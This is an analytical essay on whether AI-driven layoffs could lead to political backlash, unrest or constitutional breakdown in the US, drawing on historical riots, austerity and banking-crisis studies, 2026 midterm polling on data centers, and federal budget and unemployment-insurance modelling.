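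*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines, and matches them to the riots across 9,674 parishes. Unrest occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of parishes without one. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore also predicted adoption from the share of heavy clay soil, which suits wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably. This method gives an effect more than 16 times as large as the simple comparison. The advertisements missed many machines, which would also make the simple estimate too low, but such a wide gap suggests that the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

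The laborers put up with threshing machines for about twenty years before they rioted, and then the unrest spread within weeks. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium helped set it off. In 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, which is not a very large difference. A forecaster who knew everything about the machines could have identified the parishes at risk, but not the year the riots would start.

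During the Swing riots in England in the early 1830s, parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, probably because laborers there could leave for other work. In an article for the LSE, Caprettini and Voth conclude that alternative jobs help workers absorb the shock of a new technology. If AI takes over many kinds of office work at once, displaced workers could have fewer such jobs to move to, which would make unrest more likely. But most of the rioters couldn't vote, and most American workers can, so they might seek help through elections instead.

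The British state survived the riots, and Parliament extended the vote to more men of property in 1832. It also survived decades of hardship between 1780 and 1840, when output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 14%, according to estimates cited by Frey and colleagues. Workers repeatedly smashed machines during this period without bringing down the government, so unrest over even a long and justified grievance can stop at Level 2.

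Recessions by themselves cause less unrest than one might expect. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the *New York Times* reported in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such events a year when public spending rose, 2.7 when governments cut it by more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 when they cut it by at least 5%. Tax increases made little difference.

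Their model separates the effects of the cuts and the slump. For a country of ten million people whose economy shrinks by 2% while its government cuts spending by 1% of GDP, the model predicts 0.1 incidents a year. The prediction rises to 0.27 if the economy shrinks by 10% instead, and to 1 if the economy still shrinks by 2% but the cuts reach 10% of GDP. So whether AI layoffs lead to riots may depend more on what government does with benefits and services than on the layoffs themselves.

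Most of the additional incidents were strikes, riots and demonstrations, not coups or assassinations. A peaceful gathering of a hundred people also counts the same as an armed uprising, so a doubling of incidents could mean only more marches. The count is better evidence of how quickly people react (within the same year) than of how severe the unrest becomes.

### Banking crises and the fading of anger

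*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses data on 827 national elections in 20 advanced democracies between 1870 and 2014 to compare politics after banking crises with politics after other recessions. In the five years after a banking crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% would reach 13%. Street protests increased sharply and governing majorities shrank. Ordinary recessions had little or no effect on politics, and even severe slumps had much weaker effects if no banks had failed.

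Blame is a likely reason that banking crises and ordinary recessions have different political effects, since the depth of the slump doesn't explain the difference. In a banking crisis, voters can see the government use their taxes to rescue the banks, while an ordinary recession has no obvious culprit. Voters could blame AI layoffs on specific publicly traded companies, so a banking crisis is the better comparison for how angry people would get.

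Banking crises may be a worse comparison for how long voters would stay angry about losing jobs to AI. *The Predictability of Political Extremism* (Strether, 2015) quotes a summary by Funke and colleagues, which says that the first five years are critical and that after a decade most of the effects can't be distinguished from the historical average. Only the increase in the number of parties in parliament seems to last. But jobs usually come back after a banking crisis, which is probably one reason the anger fades. If AI prevents them from coming back, voters may stay angry longer.

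Workers displaced by automation may be easier to compensate than those displaced by foreign competition. Colantone told Bocconi University that imports ruined whole industrial districts, but firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so they generate money that a government could redistribute. That money could go to displaced workers if the political system can agree to do it.

### Turchin's theory of political collapse

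Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of historical cycles, has a theory that covers the whole distance from wages to the breakdown of states. It is called structural-demographic theory and builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on revolutions. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Workers' pay stagnates or falls while the economy grows. Turchin calls the process that moves the gains to the top a "wealth pump".
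2. The number of rich people grows, and so does the number who seek degrees and connections to join them. Positions of power and status don't keep up. This is "elite overproduction".
3. The state falls into debt and loses the public's trust, which leaves it with less money and authority to handle a crisis.
4. Some of the frustrated aspirants become a "counter-elite" and organize ordinary people's discontent against the government.
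5. The ruling group splits, and an event that a healthier society would survive sets off serious violence or a revolution.

Turchin combines the pressures in a political stress index:

$$\Psi = \text{MMP} \times \text{EMP} \times \text{SFD}$$

Mass mobilization potential (MMP) rises when wages lag behind the economy and when many young adults live in cities. Elite mobilization potential (EMP) rises with the number of people competing for each elite post. State fiscal distress (SFD) combines government debt with distrust of the state. The political stress index multiplies these three terms, so moderate growth in each produces a steep rise in the index. If each term grows by 50%, the index is 3.4 times as high.

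AI could increase three sources of political instability at once by lowering wages, eliminating professional posts and reducing income-tax revenue. The effect on elites could be especially fast. Suppose 120 people compete for every 100 professional posts, so 20 miss out. If AI eliminates a fifth of the posts, 40 miss out. Training enough extra graduates to have the same effect would take universities years.

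In 2010 Turchin forecast that instability in the United States and Western Europe would rise over the following decade and peak around 2020. The American half looks impressive after the protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. It also had the advantage of not saying how severe the instability would be. Neither the protests nor the attack led to a lasting breakdown. The model also didn't anticipate a pandemic or the killing of George Floyd, and it isn't clear how 2020 would have gone without them. (Turchin can reasonably reply that stressed societies always find a trigger.)

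Zeng, Blank and Schroeder reach a milder conclusion than Turchin in *Using AI to model future societal instability*. They agree with him that inequality creates political tension and that Trump's presidency was destabilizing, but they point out that scholars disagree about what caused the rise of populism. They replace his feedback loops with a simpler model of aging populations and strained budgets, in which the working-age share of the population falls by about 15 percentage points in China between 2010 and 2050, but by at most about four in the United States. They expect a spending crisis in China and social tension elsewhere, rather than a breakdown of the American state.

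About 75% of past societies in this predicament ended in some kind of political collapse, such as civil war or revolution, according to a figure attributed to Turchin and Goldstone in a Small Wars Journal article. The figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk to the United States, partly because many of the theory's classic cases are monarchies and empires in which the losers had no way to vote out the government. It also depends on how historians decide which societies were in this predicament. If they are more likely to notice elite overproduction in countries that later had revolutions, the figure is too high.

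### Are displaced professionals more dangerous?

In that article, the RAND researcher Timothy Heath applies the theory directly to AI. He argues that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines lacked the organization to reverse their decline, whereas educated elites have money and contacts in government, business and the military. If AI makes large numbers of them redundant, some will lead a public that is already angry. He thinks democracies are especially vulnerable because they can't purge surplus elites as autocracies do, and that they may instead start using courts and agencies against rivals. Using institutions this way could bring the country to Level 3 without riots.

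Journalists make related arguments. GZERO Media's *How AI will roil politics even if it creates more jobs* says that displaced professionals would have "powerful platforms". An essay in UnHerd (2026) argues that journalists, lawyers and policy staff produce the political system's legitimacy, so the system is in trouble when they stop believing in it.

The years after 2008 are one test of how job loss affects political stability. Many graduates entered a terrible job market, and according to UnHerd, downwardly mobile young people in the cities turned to the Occupy Wall Street protests and Bernie Sanders's two presidential campaigns. The protests and campaigns changed what Democrats talked about, but police cleared the main Occupy camps within a few months, and Sanders lost the nomination twice. All of this was Level 1. The test was mild, though, because unemployment among American college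 graduates peaked at only about 5%.

The Arab uprisings of 2011 fit the theory better. Tunisia had many unemployed graduates, and its president fled within a month of the first protests. But Tunisians had no realistic chance of removing him in an election, and the outcome depended on the army's refusal to defend him.

One weakness in the argument that laid-off professionals could destabilize a government is that their power to do so comes largely from the positions they have lost. A dismissed corporate lawyer can still write, sue and organize, but commands no troops and has lost their staff. The people best placed to overturn a constitution are military officers, police commanders, judges and senior officials, and AI is unlikely to replace them first. Riots also don't require elites; the Swing rioters, for example, were farm laborers and village craftsmen.

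Displaced professionals would also have less reason than most people to give up on legal methods, since they vote at high rates and know how to lobby. They would probably bring on Level 1 sooner and make it louder. They could plausibly push the country to Level 2 or 3, but little evidence from democracies supports this.

### Germany and the United States in the Depression

Two countries went through comparable economic disasters in the early 1930s and ended up with opposite political results.

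| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment at its worst | About 30% of employees (1932) | About 25% of the labor force (1933) |
| Age of the constitution in 1933 | 14 years | 144 years |
| Vote for parties that wanted to abolish democracy | 52% (Nazis and Communists, July 1932) | Under 1% (Communists, November 1932) |
| Main response before 1933 | Cuts in spending, wages and benefits | Limited relief |
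| Result | Dictatorship by March 1933 | A new president and the New Deal |

The American figure is a percentage of a broader group that includes farmers and the self-employed, so by a comparable measure American job losses were at least as bad. The number of people out of work therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. Both also had banking crises.

Germany's republic was weak before the slump. Ponticelli and Voth count five attempts to overthrow its government in 1923 alone, including Hitler's. From 1930 its chancellors had no reliable majority and governed by presidential emergency decree, so parliament had lost much of its power before the Nazis took over. The spending cuts probably made things worse, since austerity and unrest are closely correlated in the European data.

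Mass unemployment had made the Nazis the largest party, but Hitler became chancellor through a decision by political insiders. The Nazi vote had fallen from 37% in July 1932 to 33% in November, and Hitler never won a majority in a free election. President Hindenburg appointed him in January 1933 because conservative politicians thought they could control him.

A comparison of two countries can't show which of these differences mattered most. Autor and colleagues cite research finding that far-right movements in interwar Europe did better where the downturn lasted longer, so economic conditions did matter. But the comparison does rule out the simple short-horizon argument that enough unemployment brings down any government.

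Greece is a more recent example. Its unemployment rate passed 27% in 2013, more than half of its young workers had no job, and its government made some of the deepest spending cuts in modern Europe. There were deadly riots, and Golden Dawn, an openly extremist party, entered parliament in 2012. Yet power kept changing hands through elections, and Golden Dawn lost all its seats in 2019, roughly in line with the ten-year pattern. Huge loans from its European partners and the International Monetary Fund helped Greece, but its shock was still worse than the lower half of Amodei's range, and it did not reach Level 3.

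The United States has a much older constitution than Germany had, and its electoral system makes it very hard for a new extremist party to win seats. But candidates far from the center can win a major party's primaries instead, and the way moderates were replaced after the import shock shows that economic distress can help them do it. V-Dem also finds that the country has lost its strong checks and balances, which is another reason not to assume it would cope as well as it did in 1932.

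### How long the political lag could be

The lag depends on when you start counting. The Swing riots began 44 years after the threshing machine was invented, but for decades of that time hardly anyone used the machine. The ranges below start when layoffs noticeably raise national unemployment. The ranges for Levels 2 and 3 assume that the disruption happens, and it may well not.

| Level | Likely lag | Basis |
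|---|---|---|
| 1. Political backlash | A few months to 4 years | Votes shifted within two to four years of robot adoption; Congress took up to nine years to change after the import shock |
| 2. Breakdown of order or services | 1 to 5 years | Unrest rises in the same year as deep spending cuts; the first five years after a banking crisis are the most turbulent |
| 3. Constitutional breakdown | 3 to 10 years | Germany took a little over three years from the 1929 crash to Hitler's appointment |

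Level 1 has the best evidence. The lower end of its time range is short because a federal election is never more than two years away. German voters also reacted quickly, with the Nazi share of the vote rising from under 3% in 1928 to 18% in September 1930, less than a year after the 1929 crash.

The range for Level 2 relies more on judgment. Savings and unemployment benefits would probably have to run out before many states saw months of unrest. If workers were displaced gradually, as they were by the threshing machines, a trigger might not come for decades, and the range would not apply.

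The lower end of the Level 3 range, three years, comes from a republic that was already failing, so it is close to the fastest anyone should expect in the United States. The upper end allows for slow erosion through elections and court appointments. V-Dem, for example, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy about ten years after the country's 2008 financial crisis, which was only one cause of the decline.

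If mass layoffs began in January 2028, voters could punish incumbents that November. Level 2 would be most likely between 2029 and 2033, and Level 3 between 2031 and 2038. For AI job losses to bring down the constitutional order by the end of 2028, they would need to have started by 2025, but American unemployment has fallen since then.

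## Political backlash that comes before the job losses

In 2026 many Americans turned against AI while unemployment was falling, although in the five-step chain people lose their jobs before they turn against AI. People only need to expect harm to react politically, and an AI executive's warning or a plan to build a data center nearby can lead them to expect it.

Job losses from AI have been small compared with the alarm about them. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, put them at more than 115,000 in America in 2026 by early June, about as many people as American employers lay off or fire every two days. Yet young union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, that they worried about the careers they were just beginning. Stanford students, including skilled programmers, had similar worries, according to Mills (2026), in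 *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Unions are already bargaining over AI. In one arbitration case, journalists forced Politico's owner to shut down two AI tools that had produced error-filled reports.

Data centers give people who feel this anxiety something specific to oppose. Garekar points out that AI job losses are spread thinly, unlike the factory closures that devastated the industrial Midwest, so there is no obvious place to protest. A data center, by contrast, is in one place and often needs the town council's approval. It can also strain local water and electricity supplies while employing few people. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

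Opposition to data centers grew quickly. Few people had heard of them two years before the midterm campaign, according to *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026). By August 2026, five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on data centers in the United States that year. Developers looking for land had moved deeper into rural areas, where conservative ranchers and farmers joined left-leaning environmental groups to oppose the projects.

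### What the polls asked

McGuire cites two polls in which few Americans felt good about AI, one by the Pew Research Center in June 2025 and one by NBC News in March 2026. Later polls asked about data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites one by Gallup, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites one from Ohio. University of Massachusetts researchers describe their own survey of 1,000 adults in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

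| Poll | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Excitement and concern about AI | 10% more excited than concerned |
| Annenberg, February 2026 | AI's effect on the country over the next decade | 17% expect it to be positive |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Voters' feelings about AI | 26% positive, 46% negative |
| Gallup, May 2026 | An AI data center in the respondent's own community | 7 in 10 opposed |
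| University of Massachusetts, August 2026 | Data centers in the respondent's own community | 65% opposed: 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents, 52% of Republicans |
| Bowling Green State University, October 2026 | A temporary ban on new data centers (Ohio only) | 71% in favor |

In the NBC poll, 28% of voters were neutral or unsure. Pew lets people answer that they are equally excited and concerned, and many do, so its 10% doesn't mean that the other 90% are hostile.

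The Gallup and Massachusetts polls asked about people's own communities, where many would also oppose a landfill or a prison. When the Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental harm and 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life. A poll in Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's impact on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

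### Projects that voters stopped

In November 2026, voters in two Ohio communities overturned local decisions to allow data centers. Wilmington's city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers that February, and residents gathered enough signatures to put the rezoning on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). Voters in Ashville overturned their village's agreement for two data centers and a gas plant by a similar margin.

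Lundry counted 47 such measures, six more than the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. By both counts, the side that wanted restrictions lost only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, on a measure to require an independent review of large industrial projects in general. About 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes across all 47 measures went to the restrictive side. That side averaged 76% where the ballot mentioned data centers by name and 64% where it didn't.

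Those 260,000 voters are well under 1% of the people who normally vote in a midterm election, and they weren't a random sample. A measure often gets on the ballot because opponents have already organized and collected signatures. But the national polls also found majorities against local data centers, so the towns that voted probably differed from the rest of the country more in how strongly people objected than in which side most of them took. Mills also quotes Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, who saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes.

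### Was 2026 an AI election?

In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. The day after the vote, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) said that a majority of voters had called data centers a top issue. Lundry disagrees, saying the election was about affordability and data centers were the part of that issue voters could see.

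Data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In Cygnal's poll, AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both results can be true because a voter can call prices, health care and data centers all major factors but name only one as the most important. In a separate survey for the Associated Press, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

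If AI directly caused 1% of all voters to switch from Republican to Democrat, the margin between the parties would move by two points, which could decide a close race. But Greg Abbott won the Texas governorship by about 11 points in 2022 and lost it in 2026, so something else must have caused most of that swing. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that most voters were exhausted and exasperated by Donald Trump.

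Some of the evidence for a larger effect is weak. Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters", but it didn't say how many of the winning Republicans were. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no influence. In the exit polls, most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, but Democrats were more likely to oppose them in the first place. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a local data center but still voted mainly for Republicans.

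Voters also did not clearly trust one party more on AI. In September, a *New York Times*/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on handling the issue (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power published a poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Climate Power has an interest in that result, but both polls could be right, because a voter might trust Republicans to compete with China on AI and Democrats to keep electricity bills down.

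The effect on candidates is much clearer than the effect on votes. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, had opposed any moratorium on data centers but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Of the 34 winners in governor's races called by then, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Groups that favor faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

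AI probably tipped at most a few close races, but it changed what many winners promised to do. That makes 2026 a clear case of Level 1 that came before any mass displacement.

### McGuire's case for 2028

McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, partly because of jobs. In McGuire's view, even a temporary wave of layoffs would cause a backlash, because arguments about productivity won't comfort people who have lost their livelihoods. AI also makes hacking easier, could help an untrained person engineer a dangerous virus, and lets the government analyze location, purchase and browsing records that it can buy from data brokers without a warrant. Any of these could come to matter personally to voters, as could an American military setback caused by an enemy's better AI.

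The argument's strength is that it needs only one of these harms to happen. By McGuire's own account, AI was a nonfactor in the 2024 election, so its political importance has already grown a lot in two years, but it would have to grow much more. In the most comparable figures from 2026, about 40% of voters named the economy as the top issue and 1% said AI drove their vote.

Issues have risen that fast before. In Gallup's polls, almost nobody called terrorism the country's most important problem in early September 2001, and nearly half did a month later. But it took a catastrophe, and the concern faded before the next presidential election. The pandemic was still killing Americans on election day in 2020, but voters in the main network exit poll named the economy as their top issue twice as often as the pandemic, though more voters named the pandemic in the Associated Press survey.

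McGuire's prediction could also be right in substance but not show up in polls. A paralegal laid off because of AI in 2028 might tell a pollster that the most important issue is jobs or the cost of living. Something similar happened in 2026, when candidates attacked data centers as a cause of high electricity bills. AI will very likely be a major issue in 2028, but it is less likely to rank first in a poll unless there is an AI disaster or a wave of layoffs that people clearly blame on AI.

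### The revolt that executives are planning for

In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were preparing for a public revolt. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies working through what would happen after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The fear it describes is of a revolt after such an event, not one caused by mass unemployment. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months, or between April and October 2027.

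The planners envision a mostly political revolt. They assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI, and much of their preparation is educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. OpenAI told Axios that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Companies plan for many things that never happen, so the exercises alone are weak evidence of how likely the scenarios are. As with executives' other forecasts, the insiders' predicted dates for an attack deserve more weight than their guesses about the public's reaction. One Democratic aide told Axios that Washington had managed to cooperate during the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

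If the insiders are right, the attack would come more than a year before the 2028 election and could give AI the sudden prominence that McGuire's prediction depends on. A long power or payments outage might also reach Level 2 directly, because government could not deliver basic services. But unemployment would not have contributed to that disruption, so the insiders' prediction is not evidence of when job losses might cause disruption.

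### Attacks and threats

Some hostility to AI has already turned violent. The alleged Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 is the best-known case. Garekar reported that by June, law enforcement agencies in Philadelphia had warned that extremist groups could target data centers.

One attack and one warning can't show whether violence is increasing, and even a count of incidents would be hard to interpret at first. Suppose attacks on AI leaders or facilities happened independently, at a steady average of two a year. By chance alone, about one year in seven would have four or more. A doubling would be a reason to suspect a trend, but it could also come from chance or from increased newspaper coverage.

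The evidence of a trend would be stronger if attacks increased for several years, occurred in unconnected places, or came from an organized group that recruits and claims responsibility. A few attacks by individuals would be serious crimes but still far from Level 2. A lack of attacks wouldn't be very reassuring either, since the Swing riots followed a quiet period and grew to thousands of incidents within months.

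### Correction or the start of a breakdown?

Almost everything that opponents of AI did in 2026 was ordinary politics. They signed petitions, went to court, protested outside municipal buildings and voted, and politicians adjusted. According to Mamo, both Abbott and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Two days after the vote, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. These quick responses show that the system has some of the capacity that would have to fail before Level 2 or 3 could happen.

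People may be angry at a government they no longer expect to help. In the Annenberg survey, nearly two-thirds of Americans said government had done too little to regulate AI. Mamo said the voters he met felt that the world was "less and less in their control", and weren't angry about one specific thing AI had done. If that is their real complaint, a moratorium on data centers may not satisfy them.

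The two readings predict different things for 2027 and 2028:

| What to watch | If this is democratic correction | If it is an early stage of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Towns that voted no | Developers leave or offer better terms | State or federal officials override the vote |
| New governors and legislators | They pass rules close to what they promised | They drop the promises, and nobody can say why |
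| Opponents who lose | They appeal or run for office | Sabotage and threats become common after legal defeats |
| Federal and state officials in conflict | Courts decide, and both sides comply | One side ignores the rulings |

Federal, state and local governments will probably fight over who makes the rules. In March 2026 the White House released an AI policy framework that focused on overriding state regulations, and Trump kept defending data centers through the campaign. If the federal government cancels restrictions that 70 or 80% of a town voted for, how residents respond will be better evidence than any opinion poll. Even bitter lawsuits and primary challenges would support the first reading.

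For now the evidence favors correction, but it comes from a dispute that local voters can win. Wilmington can block a data center, but it can't stop a local insurer from buying the same AI from servers in another state and cutting its claims department. Restrictions in enough places might slow AI down nationally, and some proposals in Congress aim to do that directly. But people who won every vote on data centers and then lost their jobs anyway would have good reason to doubt that voting works, and nobody has yet seen how Americans in that position behave.

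## Whether taxes, benefits and Congress could absorb a fast shock

Whether laid-off workers give up on voting would depend a good deal on what government did for them in the first few months. Quick payments could keep the reaction to a wave of layoffs from going beyond political backlash. Government could also make things worse by paying late or by cutting services when tax revenue falls. In Ponticelli and Voth's European data, deep spending cuts are linked to much more unrest than slumps alone.

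### How job losses reach the federal budget

Most federal revenue comes from taxes on wages. Individual income taxes supply 52% of revenue this fiscal year and corporate taxes around 6%, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). Most of the rest is payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare. The RAND report *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) puts individual income and payroll taxes together at 84% of revenue in 2024. That figure overstates the dependence on wages, because people also pay individual income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits. A later RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), puts labor's share at about two-thirds.

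When AI replaces an employee, the wages don't disappear. They turn into profit for the employer or the AI supplier, or into lower prices for customers. But government taxes profit more lightly than pay. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much more lightly:

1. New investments that earn just enough to cover their funding costs face a federal tax rate of roughly 10%.
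2. Profits above that level, and income from existing assets, face the 21% corporate tax and then an effective tax of about 9% on shareholders' gains. (The second rate is low because shareholders can put off selling, and their heirs never owe tax on gains made before the inheritance.) Together that makes 1 − 0.79 × 0.91, or 28%.
3. An even split between the two kinds of income gives 19%, which the three economists reduce to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

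The richest fifth of households, who would receive most of this money, pay an average tax rate of 25.9% on their total income. Some of the inputs are guesses, especially the even split, but the direction of the result is fairly certain.

Price and Suresh's scenarios depend on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices or have to sell at cost.

| | AI companies charge monopoly prices | AI sells at or near cost |
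|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find new jobs | A shock like a recession while people change jobs; higher profits replace part of the lost tax | A similar shock, with little AI profit to tax |
| They don't | Wage taxes fall for good, and profits replace only part of them | Wage taxes fall for good, and falling prices shrink corporate tax receipts too |

The framework covers an economy in which AI has replaced all human labor and a transition in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce. Even when displaced workers find work at similar pay, tax revenue falls as much as it would in a recession. Under monopoly pricing, most of the lost wages become business profit, but Congress would have to roughly double corporate tax rates to tax that profit as heavily as it taxes labor.

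The bottom right corner is the worst for the Treasury but not necessarily for the unemployed. If AI makes legal advice and accounting nearly free, a laid-off worker's savings go further. But rent and groceries may not get cheaper, and debts stay the same size while incomes fall.

### What five million layoffs would cost

Suppose AI displaces 5 million office workers who earn $80,000 each, and all of them stay out of work for a year. Counting both the employer's and the employee's payroll tax, each had brought in about $20,000 a year in federal revenue, a quarter of their pay. Each now collects $600 a week in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, or $15,600. The cost to government in the first year is

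$$C = N\,\bigl[\,w(\tau_L - s\,\tau_K) + b\,\bigr]$$

where *N* is the number of workers, *w* their former pay, τ_L the tax rate on it (25%), τ_K the rate on capital income (15%, from Dynan and colleagues), *s* the share of the saved wages that ends up as taxable profit, and *b* the benefit. The second column below uses 17 million people, about 10% of the labor force, as in RAND's transition case.

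| First-year effect | 5 million displaced | 17 million displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income and payroll tax | $100 billion | $340 billion |
| Unemployment benefits | $78 billion | $265 billion |
| Tax on new profits, if all the savings become profit | $60 billion | $204 billion |
| Net cost if all the savings become profit | $118 billion | $401 billion |
| Net cost if customers get all the savings | $178 billion | $605 billion |
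| Net cost as a share of a $32 trillion economy | 0.4–0.6% | 1.3–1.9% |

These figures are not RAND's, and they leave out health insurance, state taxes and the businesses that lose customers when 5 million people cut their spending. They also depend on who loses their job. A lawyer earning $250,000 pays about $80,000 in the same taxes, as much as four of the office workers combined, and Wenger expects AI to hit highly paid workers hardest.

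The federal government could borrow even the $605 billion. That is a little over a quarter of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects for 2030, and in 2020 the government ran a deficit of about $3.1 trillion. The budget would look better in the second year because the 26 weeks of benefits would have run out, but by then many of the workers would also be running out of savings.

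States have less room to absorb a shock. Dynan and colleagues point out that fiscal rules keep states' operating budgets close to balance, so a state that loses income tax revenue has to raise other taxes, use up its reserves or cut schools and services. If federal aid doesn't come, layoffs could therefore lead to austerity in the same year without any federal decision to impose it.

### Growth pays, but later

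If AI displaces workers because it is very productive, the economy should also grow faster. The Yale Budget Lab modeled a rapid-AI scenario, with 3.3% annual economic growth and a falling share of income going to workers, and found that it would add $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). That would roughly cover the cost of the 5 million layoffs but not of 17 million.

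The difficulty is timing, because benefits fall due in the week after a layoff, whereas growth takes most of a decade to compound. One extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would bring in $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion by 2036, according to Reason (2026). According to Yale researchers cited in Fortune (2026), AI could completely reverse the rise in the national debt only if government stopped supporting displaced workers. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that a once-in-a-generation productivity shock could cut deficits by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but that income support, longer lives and other side effects could cancel more than half of that reduction.

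Some economists doubt that the tax base is in danger. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, notes that labor's share of American income stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, despite enormous technological change. It also argues that automation tends to move workers into other occupations, and that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment. This history is reassuring about technologies that left people other work to do, but people who expect disruption within years deny that AI will do the same.

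In the harshest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, AI raises unemployment by 2 percentage points, lowers labor force participation by 4, and sends all the extra income to owners of capital in the richest fifth. Surprisingly, federal debt still ends up lower than it otherwise would, at about 126% of GDP in three decades rather than 175%, because the economy is a third larger. But that scenario spreads the losses over 30 years and assumes that Congress lets much of its spending shrink relative to the economy. If the same losses came in three years, growth would have only a tenth of the time to build up.

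Growth could also be very fast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Anthropic Institute, models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but annual growth rises to 15%. At that rate, the economy would grow by a third in about two years, which would bring total wages back to where they started (0.45 × 1.33 ≈ 0.60). Government could then afford generous help, and the fight would be over who got it. The budget would be worse off if AI could replace an accountant but added little to what the economy produces.

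### What unemployment insurance is for

Unemployment insurance would respond first, because it already exists and pays out regardless of what caused the layoff. A laid-off worker generally gets about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, though Florida and North Carolina have paid for as few as 12. When a state's unemployment is high, a standing federal program can add 13 or 20 more weeks.

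Unemployment insurance suits temporary layoffs, such as when a factory shuts for the winter and workers need money for a few months until they return to the same job at the same pay. Someone whose occupation is disappearing has to learn new skills or move into another field, which can take well over six months. Dynan and colleagues describe two other mismatches. The cap on benefits leaves well-paid workers with a small fraction of their income. At $600 a week, someone who earned $100,000 a year gets 31% of it. Benefits also stop as soon as a person takes a new job, even if it pays half as much. People who were never hired mostly don't receive benefits.

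Congress could raise unemployment benefits and extend them, but research that Dynan and colleagues cite finds that people search harder for work, and accept lower pay, as their benefits near an end. This effect matters less when there are few jobs to find.

Workers displaced by past economic shocks have often fared badly. A decade after the telephone system switched from operators to machines, former operators were often in lower-paid occupations or had stopped working. Employment generally recovered in places hit by Chinese imports, but almost entirely because new workers took jobs there, rather than those who had lost their jobs.

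### The test of 2020

The pandemic produced a shock as large as the one Amodei warns of, and it came much faster. Unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April and stayed above 10% for four months.

Congress responded quickly to the pandemic in 2020. President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13 and two weeks later signed the CARES Act, a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion that the Senate had passed 96–0. The law sent most adults $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, extended those benefits by 13 weeks and opened them to the self-employed. The first direct payments reached bank accounts in mid-April.

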